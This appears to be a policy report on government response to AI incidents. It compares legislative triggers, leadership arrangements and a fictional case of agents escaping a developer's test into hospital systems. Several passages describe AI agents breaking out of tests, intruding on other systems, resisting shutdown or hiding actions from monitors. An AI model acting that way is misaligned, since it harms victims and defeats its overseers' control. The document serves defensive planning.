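The evidence on why officials hesitate is stronger because some of them wrote their reasons down. Internal WHO emails and documents obtained by the Associated Press in 2015 show that officials worried in June 2014 that declaring an Ebola emergency could anger the affected countries and damage their economies. British officials worried in 2020 about losing in court and looking incompetent. In both cases, officials could see at once the trouble a declaration would cause, whereas the harm from waiting was uncertain and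 would fall mostly on other people.

That calculation might change if the first step had smaller consequences, but it will not change much if officials are simply told to be braver. A call-out that requires a dozen organisations to join an hour-long private call need not frighten markets, close borders or suggest that the government has lost control. Nobody should blame the organisation that sends it for a false alarm raised in good faith. Public declarations and emergency powers can then wait until responders know more.

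## What should trigger a call-out for an AI incident?

A private call between a dozen organisations can be justified on much weaker evidence than an order to shut down a model. But most AI triggers that legislators and officials have drafted are for shutdown orders or written reports, so a government that wants a trigger for attendance will have to adapt one.

### The bills before Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced two bills in the House of Representatives that would each let the federal government restrict a dangerous model.

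The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the "covered incidents" that would justify an order. One is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The others, which require no harm, include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding an action or ability from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The company would usually see these signs first, in its own logs, and would have 15 days to report them.

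The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA and consulting two other senior officials, would decide whether an incident had occurred. The Secretary could then order the company to suspend some accounts, cut off all users or shut down the model, in proportion to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

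Read literally, the list would cover an office assistant that hid one failed step from a monitor, so proportionality has to be the main limit. Yet the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anadolu Agency concluded that the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an evaluation, would not necessarily have activated the law. A government lawyer could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, and that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the three main incidents of 2026 all arose from companies' internal tests.

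The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats reports and orders separately. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had facts to support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The bill covers four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, certain deception by a model against its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that only the last requires harm. According to the essay, "loss of control" covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. That interpretation is plausible, but the bill doesn't define the term.

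Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after deciding that there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon such as a biological or cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed evaluators, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding such a risk.

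Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in a House committee, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* described Congress in September as unlikely to do anything substantive soon.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, the AEGIS Act, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The article says the risk must also be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing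 an assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department could not order a model blocked itself and would have to persuade a federal judge to do so. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the bill does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

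Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He took the figures from California law and conceded that it is probably time to reconsider them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and responds that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so a government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. He adds that the Hugging Face break-in would have triggered nothing under thresholds this high. He is right that it would not have triggered the power to block a model, but Cimino says the draft also requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in.

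### Triggers outside Congress

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state shut down a model in an emergency. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) describes the trigger as a model that malfunctions and gives no figure for deaths or damage. The government rejected the idea, replying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a shutdown power, because a British order might not reach machines abroad, but it is much weaker against a call-out, because a foreign developer that joins the call can stop its own agents wherever they are running.

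A Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that it sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The incidents it covers include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Under the guide, the company providing the service must detect the incident, preferably by automatically monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and then follow steps that run from early warning to recovery. The four levels allow a small first response, as at nuclear plants. But the guide is not binding, and because it concerns services, a company could argue that it doesn't cover an escape from an internal test.

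In October, the US agencies defined a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The definition covers tests, and the company running the agents decides whether an incident has occurred. The practices the agencies set out are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably.

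The definition excludes agents that a criminal has tricked. That distinction is useful to an engineer working out what went wrong, but it should not affect the call-out, because a victim cannot tell a tricked agent from one acting unprompted and needs the same help either way.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes the lowest trigger. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help technical users who lack security expertise find and exploit software flaws. If such a user did so with the model's help, that would be an incident even if nobody was harmed. The developer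 would have 24 hours to tell a government agency, which could then coordinate containment.

Ortega's test could catch near misses that no legislator had thought of. However, developers would write the claims, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. A new research paper could also undermine a claim without requiring an urgent response, so the test is better suited to triggering reports than emergency call-outs.

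| Trigger | Who would probably see it first | Who decides | What follows | Would the July break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Developer | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order to restrict or shut down the model | Doubtful, because it began in a test |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer or licensed evaluator | Developer for reports; Commerce Secretary for orders | Report within 72 hours; order to suspend or restrict | Probably for a report, but not for an order |
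| Anthropic's draft | Developer or registered evaluator | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Court order blocking the model | Probably for a report, but not for an order |
| UK amendment | Not specified | The government | Shutdown | Unclear |
| Chinese guide | Service provider | Service provider | Steps from early warning to recovery | Unclear, because it was not a public service |
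| US agencies' practices | Company running the agents | The same company | Shut down agents, warn those affected, report voluntarily | Yes |
| Ortega's proposal | Developer | Developer, then a government agency | Notice within 24 hours; coordinated containment | Only if the developer had already released the model |

Most of these triggers depend on the responsible company recognising its own incident. None would require every developer to check whether an unidentified attacker was theirs, which is what Hugging Face needed on 13 July.

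### Why can attendance need so little evidence?

Whether a call-out is worth making depends on its cost, how likely the incident is to be serious, and how much the call-out would save if it is. All the figures in this calculation are invented.

Suppose a call-out costs $200,000 in staff time and disruption, and saves $20 million if the incident turns out to be serious. The cost is the same either way, so calling saves money on average when the chance of a serious incident is above $200,000 ÷ $20 million, or 1%. Now suppose shutting down a popular model costs its users and developer $500 million, and averts $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. The shutdown saves money on average only when the chance of real danger is above 50%. An official who thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger should therefore call the group immediately but not yet order the shutdown.

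The call will also improve the evidence for any later order. If a developer finds its own agents in the victim's records, a 10% suspicion becomes near certainty, and the developer will probably stop the agents without an order.

The 50% figure depends heavily on the stakes. If the same shutdown could avert $50 billion of damage, a 1% chance of doing so would justify it, which supports Mowshowitz's view that officials should not wait for proof of an irreversible disaster. Smaller orders also need less evidence. Cutting a model's agents off from the internet for a day might cost $5 million, which a 0.5% chance of averting $1 billion of damage would justify. Both House bills allow such partial restrictions. But an order overrides a company's right to run its business, so the law should require written reasons and a review, as well as an expected benefit that at least matches the cost.

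### The price of a low threshold

At exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 call-outs are false alarms. Those 100 call-outs cost $20 million and save $20 million, so the group gains nothing. The next table, which also uses invented figures, shows what happens when an agency receives a mixture of alerts in a year.

| Strength of alert | Alerts a year | Chance that each is serious | Net gain from calling on all of them |
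|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 0.5% | Loss of $6 million |
| Middling | 30 | 2% | $6 million |
| Strong | 10 | 20% | $38 million |

An agency that called out the group whenever the chance of a serious incident was above 1% would do so 40 times a year, and two or three of those incidents would be serious. If it ignored the middling alerts, it would call out the group 10 times a year, two of them for serious incidents on average, and would keep $38 million of the $44 million gain.

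The other $6 million also depends on engineers answering the fortieth call as promptly as the first, which they probably won't. Companies will start sending juniors, and people will join late. If the extra calls halved what every call-out saved, responding to the middling alerts would gain nothing and responding to the strong ones would gain only $18 million. With these figures, a threshold of around 5% would be more sensible than 1%.

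Middling alerts still deserve some response, and the cheapest is a request to search records. If a search by every company cost $20,000 in total and a match saved the same $20 million, the request would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a match was above 0.1%. Software could do much of the searching without waking staff.

No duty officer can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance at night, so the people who write the rules need to use the percentages to choose visible events that are likely enough to be serious. The officer then only has to check whether one of those events has happened.

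### Harm or behaviour?

Harm is the easier kind of trigger to write into law. A threshold such as 50 casualties is hard for an official to interpret loosely, and it covers misuse, where the model does what a criminal wants. But a response that waits for actual harm starts too late, and disputes about predicted harm are hard to settle. For example, nobody at Hugging Face could have shown on 13 July that $1 billion of damage was foreseeable.

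Drafting choices also produce odd results, because the same incident can pass the casualty threshold in one Act and miss it in another. If an AI system caused a chemical leak that seriously injured 60 people but killed none, the casualties would exceed the figure in the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act counts only deaths, and sets the figure at 10, so the leak would qualify under that Act only if it caused $100 million of damage or involved one of the behaviours it lists.

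Triggers based on behaviour work earlier, and a developer can program its monitors to look for them. But AI agents often break small rules, which can set off these triggers even though it usually does not matter. These triggers also miss misuse by criminals whose instructions the model follows faithfully.

An AI system's behaviour is a much better guide to whether a call-out is needed when combined with two facts that are fairly easy to establish: whether the system has reached somebody else's computers, and whether anyone can confirm that it has stopped. The agents at Hugging Face had reached its computers, and nobody there could confirm that they had stopped, because nobody knew whose they were or whether they would return. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police also reached somebody else's computers, but by the time Anthropic found it, Anthropic could end the process that had sent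 it. Deaths, or danger to an essential service, should be enough for a call-out whatever the AI system was doing.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Suppose a company's billing agent wrongly takes $200 from each of six million customers over a year. The losses total $1.2 billion, but the FRONTIER Act counts only damage from "a single incident", and the company could argue that there were six million separate incidents. The Kill Switch Act does not contain that phrase, so officials could more easily add the losses together.

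Slow harm of this kind rarely needs a call-out within minutes. A regulator can order refunds next week, and engineers will work better after a night's sleep. The lead agency should still keep a running total of losses from the same cause and arrange an ordinary meeting when the total grows large, so that the case isn't overlooked because each day's losses were small.

Repeated near misses are more urgent than isolated ones. Each of the warning signs OpenAI saw between May and early July might have looked manageable by itself. A rule that treats a second similar near miss within 30 days as more serious than the first would make somebody consider the pattern.

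### Companies that keep quiet

A company can avoid missing the deadlines in these bills by not looking for incidents. If it does find one, it has reasons to describe it as minor, since a report might lead to an order, a lawsuit or bad headlines. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little because the deadline starts running before the company has finished investigating. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, which gives a company some reason to report what it finds.

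Other people also need to be able to raise the alarm. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but officials would have to review only developers' reports. The Act's licensed evaluators would have access to a developer's records, but their 72-hour reporting deadline is too long during an attack. Under Anthropic's draft, the reporting period would start only when an evaluator completes its assessment, and evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

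A victim, a compute provider or an AI security institute may know about an attack before the responsible developer does, so any of them should be able to ring the lead agency's duty officer and ask for a search. Either the officer's agreement or a joint request from any two core members should be enough for a full call-out. The joint request is needed in case the officer is too cautious or the agency has political reasons to wait. Requiring two members makes it harder for one developer to use the group to harass a rival. A call-out also depends on knowing whom to ring. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register three contacts with the Commerce Department, but it does not require any of them to answer at night.

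### Preventing political misuse

A company has reason to fear that officials will use an emergency power to punish it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that this came less than two weeks after an executive order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February. None of this shows that the June controls were political, but there was no public finding that an outsider could test.

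The FRONTIER Act deals with this more thoroughly than the Kill Switch Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Act's process would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's text applies this limit to the President too. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and could not repeat a provisional order on the same facts.

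However, the Secretary can issue a provisional order before making a full written finding, and no court could review it until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. The company could get a hearing, but the Secretary may choose the officer who conducts it. A baseless order could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a judge considered the facts. The Kill Switch Act would let a company go straight to an appeals court, but orders under it would have no expiry date.

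Anthropic's draft offers the strongest protection because a judge decides before anything happens. Going to a judge first need not be slow. Mowshowitz points out that the government can already get a temporary court order against an imminent workplace danger without notifying the employer. A reasonable compromise would be to let a minister's order take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extends it.

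Officials could misuse call-outs too, by repeatedly summoning a company they dislike or by trying to get details of its unreleased models. This would do less damage, so the safeguards can be lighter. Every core member should receive the same message, the duty officer should record the reason for it, and a legislative committee should be able to see the full list of call-outs, including requests the officer refused.

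### A graded scheme

The scheme below is a synthesis of these proposals, and no government has adopted it. Its time limits are starting points.

| Level | What somebody observes | Who can start it | What follows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An AI agent breaks significant limits inside a company, or the company finds a past intrusion that has stopped | The developer must; its staff and evaluators may | The developer pauses the activity, rings the duty officer and warns any victim the same day | When the officer is satisfied that the activity has stopped |
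| Search | A victim reports an attack that may involve AI agents of unknown origin, or a company has a second similar near miss within 30 days | The duty officer, at anyone's request | Every frontier developer and large compute provider checks its records and replies within two hours | When all have replied |
| Call-out | A search finds a match and nobody can confirm that the agents have stopped; or AI-related harm is spreading, has killed someone or threatens an essential service | The duty officer, or any two core members | The duty to attend begins | After 24 hours, unless the officer renews it with reasons |
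| Emergency order | There is an imminent risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and the company cannot or will not remove it | A named minister, in writing | The narrowest order likely to work | After 72 hours, unless a judge extends it |

On 27 June, OpenAI would have had to pause its test and give notice. On 5 July, its second near miss would have prompted a search. That search might have found nothing, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face reported unknown intruders a week later, the duty officer would already have known which company was having trouble with its agents. A match between the intruders and those agents that day would have led to a call-out.

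The Medicare breach and the false police tip would have needed only a notice, because the activity had stopped before the companies discovered it. Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI in mid-August instead of September. None of the three cases would have justified an emergency order at any level in the table.

The lead agency should publish each year how many alerts it received, how many led to a search or a call-out, and how many proved serious. If fewer than one call-out in 20 was serious, the agency should tighten the trigger. If a serious incident happened without a call-out, the agency should find out which sign people saw and add it to the list.

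## Who should lead, and how would a response run?

A call-out can put a dozen companies and agencies on the same call within half an hour, and somebody has to chair it, settle disagreements and answer to the public for the result. Governments arrange leadership in three main ways: a lead department backed by a central committee, a single command structure that every agency joins, and a planned change of leader once the emergency turns into a clean-up.

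### A lead department and a central committee

Britain's system of lead departments puts the Treasury in charge if the banking system fails. If an emergency is too large for one department, the Prime Minister's Office can activate COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The UK government's Amber Book advises that, when in doubt, it is generally better to activate COBR and stand it down later.

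COBR has no fixed membership. The Cabinet Office sends a calling notice to whichever departments and outside bodies the emergency involves, and those who attend must be able to commit their organisation's resources at short notice. Officials usually meet first to work out what ministers need to decide. Ministers then decide together, and their decisions bind the whole government. Departments and local services carry them out. Scientists advise through a separate group, SAGE, which takes no decisions.

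One senior official coordinates the response. If it is unclear who that should be, the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, does the job until they appoint someone.

An AI incident might well need that fallback. The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) assigns a lead for 46 types of emergency, including plant pests and volcanic ash, but has no entry for AI. It also gives several jobs to the technology ministry, which Andy Burnham broke up in July 2026. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and telecoms went to the digital ministry, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake that would make coordination harder.

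The missing entry is partly deliberate. British officials separate acute risks, such as floods, from chronic ones that do their damage over years. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 National Risk Register refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that chronic risks have no lead department because they cut across the whole of government. That makes sense for AI's effect on jobs, but AI agents running out of control on a hospital's computers are an acute problem. The list covers the damage, since the health department leads in England when a cyber attack disrupts health services, but it doesn't assign a lead for dealing with the agents.

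An internal review said the lead department model needed a refresh. It found that the centre of government had no way to carry experience from one crisis to the next, and recommended a permanent crisis team in the Cabinet Office (Civil Service World, *'Significant overhaul is needed'*). Under the 2025 Amber Book, the Cabinet Office takes on a leadership role in the very largest crises (Civil Service World, *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*).

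### Incident command and unified command

The American system began with Californian firefighters in the 1970s, according to FEMA's *Course Introduction*. An incident commander sets the objectives, and four sections handle operations, planning, logistics and money. FEMA's *The Incident Command System* explains that agencies use the same structure nationwide, so a crew from another state arrives knowing whom to report to.

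When several agencies have a legal role, they can form a unified command. Their commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, but each agency keeps its own authority and accountability, as FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* describes. This would suit an AI incident in which a cyber agency knows how to stop the agents and a health ministry is responsible for the patients, because neither can hand its legal powers to the other. The drawback is that no single commander can settle a disagreement, so the commanders have to refer it to their superiors.

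The disaster researchers Buck, Trainor and Aguirre concluded in 2006 that incident command works best among official responders who have trained together. They concluded that it works less well when many outsiders take part, and AI engineers would be outsiders.

### Changing the leader for recovery

The people best at stopping an emergency may not be the best at repairing the damage. In England, the environment ministry leads while a flood is rising, and the housing ministry leads the recovery. In an evacuation from abroad, the Foreign Office leads until the evacuees reach Britain, and the housing ministry then arranges for them to settle.

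COBR's arrangements should not normally last more than three or four weeks, because keeping them going leaves officials less able to deal with another crisis. The Amber Book therefore asks the senior official to decide early what would justify standing down. FEMA requires a briefing for the incoming commander at every transfer and expects everyone working on the incident to hear about the change.

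| Model | Who decides | Who advises | Who carries out decisions | Main risk in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department with COBR | Ministers collectively; the lead department on smaller matters | Officials, SAGE, invited outsiders | Departments, agencies and local services | Ministers meet too slowly |
| Unified command | The agencies' commanders jointly | The planning section and technical specialists | The operations section | Deadlock, or companies that do not know the system |
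| Change of leader for recovery | The response lead, then the recovery lead | The outgoing team, at the handover | Mostly the organisations repairing the damage | A job falls between the two leads |

The speed of AI agents is the main reason not to rely on COBR alone. In the Amber Book's model timetable, ministers meet seven hours after the secretariat's first meeting of the day, from the second day of a crisis. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments have designed their systems for. A small unified command should therefore handle containment, within limits ministers have agreed beforehand, and COBR should deal with the wider effects.

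### Which agency should lead on AI?

| Candidate | Authority | Expertise | Round-the-clock staff | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency | Few powers over AI companies | Strong on break-ins, weaker on how models behave | Yes | Good for CISA, which is civilian; weaker for Britain's centre, which belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| Technology ministry | Can propose laws and may hold licensing powers | Strong on policy | Not usually | Strong, through a minister |
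| AI security institute | Usually none | The best in government on advanced models | Not usually | Through its parent department |
| Emergency-management agency | Can bring departments together; rarely commands companies | Strong on coordination, weak on AI | Yes | Strong |
| Intelligence chief | Access to the head of government; few powers over companies | Strong on foreign threats | Yes | Weak, because much of the work is secret |

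The cyber agency is the best choice to lead the first hours of a response, because it already takes calls at night and victims know to call it. Most of the serious incidents of 2026 also looked like ordinary computer break-ins to the organisations they affected.

The best objection to having the cyber agency respond first comes from Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. They point out that if an AI system coaches someone in making a biological weapon, nobody has breached a computer, so responders following a cyber plan would call in the wrong people and take the wrong steps. They want Australia to treat AI as a separate hazard with its own plan. They are right about the plan, but the cyber agency could still take the first call under it. The agency would open every response, then pass the lead to the health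 ministry or the police as soon as it became clear that the danger lay elsewhere.

A cyber agency still needs a minister above it to make the hard decisions and answer for them. In Britain that should be a Cabinet Office minister, since the department now has both COBR and the AI Security Institute. Parliament already treats the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as the person to ask. On 4 September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to him about the break-in at Hugging Face, asking whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and promising to publish his reply. Its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), addresses him as a minister in two departments, which shows how unsettled the arrangements are.

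Giving the Cabinet Office this job makes it a party to the disputes between departments that it is supposed to settle during a crisis, which makes them harder to settle. It is also responsible for spreading AI through the civil service and promoting economic growth from it, so its officials might hesitate to recommend switching off a popular product. Someone from outside the AI team should therefore chair COBR whenever the two sides of the department's work conflict.

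Whoever leads a British response would have to rely largely on persuasion for now. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that October's plans created no new regulatory power and placed no obligation on developers.

In the United States, CISA should run the response and the Secretary of Homeland Security should be accountable for it. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so it would need more money and people first. Jay Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence, has better access to the President, but many of the people responding to an AI incident would have no security clearance, and intelligence chiefs tend to tell such people little, both by habit and because of the rules they work under. Clayton's office could supply intelligence to the response, as it already does for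 cyber attacks.

The AI institutes should advise. Britain's is due to receive an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and some of that could pay for a night rota. Its American counterpart looks less stable. Capacity's *Global AI leadership shakeup* reports that Chris Fall resigned as its director three months after taking the post.

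### The developer as expert and suspect

Whoever leads will depend on a company that may have caused the problem. The US government was in this position in 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left oil pouring from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Under US law, the company responsible for a spill must pay for the clean-up and is expected to do much of the work under federal direction. BP therefore joined the unified command alongside the Coast Guard and other agencies.

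Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral in charge of the national response, faced demands to push BP aside and asked what he would replace it with. BP and its contractors had the underwater robots and the engineers who knew the well. Keeping them was probably the right decision, because the government had nothing comparable and BP's crews eventually capped the well.

The arrangement worked worst at establishing the facts. For about a month the official estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later put the early flow at about 62,000. The presidential commission that examined the spill thought the low figures might have hindered attempts to contain it. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had told legislators about the flow. Many people also believed BP was in charge, and joint announcements by the company and the government added to that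 impression.

By July, government scientists knew enough to check BP's work. When crews closed a new cap on the well, the pressure was lower than expected, which could have meant that oil was escaping underground. A scientist at the US Geological Survey worked through the night on a separate calculation and found a harmless explanation, and the cap stayed shut.

American air-accident investigators have stricter rules for companies that may be at fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) invites organisations to join an investigation as "parties" if their staff or products were involved and they can supply technical experts. After a crash, these might include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. Their experts examine wreckage and records in groups led by an NTSB investigator. The parties may propose conclusions in writing, but the board alone does the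 analysis and decides the cause. Lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people claiming compensation may not take part.

The system gives investigators help from people who know the aircraft in detail, at little cost to the public. The board can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after an executive told reporters about the open investigation into a panel that blew out of an airliner in flight.

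Critics say the parties have too much at stake. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study that the board commissioned, warned of conflicts of interest when a crash could lead to enormous lawsuits, and urged the board to use more independent experts. Victims' families cannot become parties, so the manufacturer has more access to the evidence than the people it may have harmed.

An AI developer should have a practical role like BP's, but with the limits placed on a manufacturer. It should stop its agents, supply records and answer technical questions, but it should not chair the response, keep the official record of facts or speak to the public for the group. These limits should apply to every developer from the start, because any of them may turn out to own the agents. Company lawyers can advise their clients on a separate call.

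An important claim from the developer, such as "all the agents have stopped", needs checking against records from the victim and the compute provider. The AI security institute is best placed to do this. A rival developer would also have the skills, but it might gain from making its competitor look bad. Unlike an air-accident investigator, who can spend a year checking, the chair of an emergency call may have to act on the developer's word and check it an hour later.

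### Two days in an invented case

The following fictional case takes place in England and assumes the government has set up the arrangement described so far, with a duty officer at the national cyber agency. A developer is testing AI agents on machines rented from a cloud company. Some of the agents escape and enter the software that several hospitals use for appointments and test results.

| Time | What happens | Who decides | Where it could fail |
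|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 2.10 am | Night staff at a hospital see unknown accounts changing records. They lock the accounts, switch to paper and ring the cyber agency | The hospital | Staff log an ordinary fault and leave it until Monday |
| 2.40 am | A second hospital reports the same thing. The duty officer suspects AI agents, sends the call-out and asks every company to search its records | Duty officer | The officer waits for proof that AI is involved |
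| 3.10 am | The first meeting lasts 20 minutes. The core members join, with the health department | Duty officer, as chair | Forty people introduce themselves |
| 3.50 am | The cloud company traces the activity to machines that it rents to one of the developers | Cloud company | The developer has already reported no match, because it searched only its own machines |
| 4.10 am | The developer stops the test | Developer | Its representative cannot reach the team that rented the machines |
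| 4.30 am | The cloud company finds agents in a second customer's account, and the group agrees how to contain them | Cyber agency and health department jointly | They disagree, and nobody wakes a minister |
| 6 am | The cyber agency issues the first written picture of the facts | Cyber agency, after checks by the AI Security Institute | The developer's guess at the damage becomes the official figure |
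| 7.30 am | The health department makes a public statement | Health minister | The minister promises that patients' data is safe before anyone knows |
| 10 am | COBR meets to discuss cancelled operations and help for hospitals | Ministers | They reopen the containment decision and delay it |
| 8 pm | Hospitals, the cloud company and the institute have seen no agent activity for over 14 hours | Cyber agency | Everyone relies on the same incomplete records |
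| Sunday, 2.40 am | The duty officer renews the call-out for the developer and the cloud company | Duty officer | The 24-hour limit passes unnoticed and the duty to attend lapses |
| 2 pm | The first hospital reconnects its systems | The hospital, on the cyber agency's advice | A password that the agents stole still works |
| 6 pm | The health department takes over the lead for recovery | Both leads | Nobody takes on the job of checking altered test results |
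| Monday, 2.10 am | The cyber agency ends the call-out after a second quiet night | Duty officer | It releases the developer while some machines remain unchecked |

The first meeting needs to establish only what people have seen, whether anyone is in danger, who is missing from the call, and what each member will do in the next hour. A longer discussion would keep engineers from their work. By 5 am the uninvolved developers have checked that the agents are not using their services either, and the duty officer lets them leave the call.

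The search has to include compute providers, as the cloud company's discovery at 3.50 shows. The developer had answered honestly but forgotten about machines it did not own. The cloud company gives the customer's name only to the duty officer, who then rings the developer.

#### The containment decision

By 4.30 am the developer has stopped every agent it knows about. But others have broken into the account of a different customer of the cloud company, a firm whose software 40 emergency departments use to record patients' details. The cloud company cannot quickly tell the agents' activity from the firm's own.

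Cutting off the whole account at once may leave doctors unable to check a patient's allergies during treatment, but waiting may let the agents alter more records. The health department's duty official says the emergency departments need about an hour to print what they need and switch to paper. The cyber agency asks the cloud company to block the account's connections to the other hospital systems immediately and to disconnect the rest at 5.30. The cloud company keeps copies of the machines as evidence.

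Cutting everything off at 4.35 could have been right if the agents had been changing drug doses. That decision depends on medical facts, so the cyber agency should not take it alone. If the cloud company refused, the minister could issue an emergency order. Grundy and Sadler recommend settling in advance who can authorise each option, such as restricting a model or isolating a system, and how it would affect essential services. Had this been done, the group would have known how long hospitals can manage on paper.

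They may have to manage for some time. In November 2026 a cyber attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and officials took services offline as a precaution. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that payments continued but some services were still offline a week later.

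#### The shared picture and the public statement

COBR works from a document called the Commonly Recognised Information Picture, which gives everyone the same account of events. For an AI incident, each line should also state who observed the fact and whether anybody else has checked it. At 6 am, part of it might read:

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents changed records at four hospitals | The hospitals' own logs | Confirmed |
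| All the developer's agents have stopped | Developer | The institute is checking |
| Somebody has copied patients' data | None | Unknown |

The middle line is the most likely to cause trouble, because a developer can overlook a model that is still running, as OpenAI did in July 2026. If officials leave out "the institute is checking" when they summarise the document for ministers, they will present an unchecked claim as fact.

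The health department should speak first because patients need instructions more than they need to hear about the agents. Its statement names the hospitals, tells people with appointments whether to come, and gives a time for the next update. The Amber Book recommends admitting uncertainty and putting factual advice ahead of reassurance, so the minister should say that nobody yet knows whether the agents copied any data. In Britain, who signs off such messages depends on the severity of the crisis, according to the Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model*. Officials should therefore agree who will sign off before they start drafting.

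The statement should also name the developer, which by then has confirmed that the agents are its own. Reporters would probably learn the name within hours, and a government that had concealed it would appear to be protecting the company. The developer can publish its account afterwards, but it should leave claims about patient harm to the hospitals.

#### The handover

By Sunday evening the remaining work is mostly medical and administrative. Hospitals have to rebook appointments and compare thousands of test results with the laboratories' copies. The health department is better at this than a cyber agency, and in England it officially leads both the response to disrupted health services and the recovery.

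The cyber agency should stay involved after 6 pm, keeping the call-out open overnight in case the agents return. Its written handover should list every unfinished job and name the person responsible for each. The most important person to name is the doctor in charge of checking the altered results, because a wrong result could still harm a patient weeks after the last agent has stopped.

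## How can foreign companies and governments be brought in?

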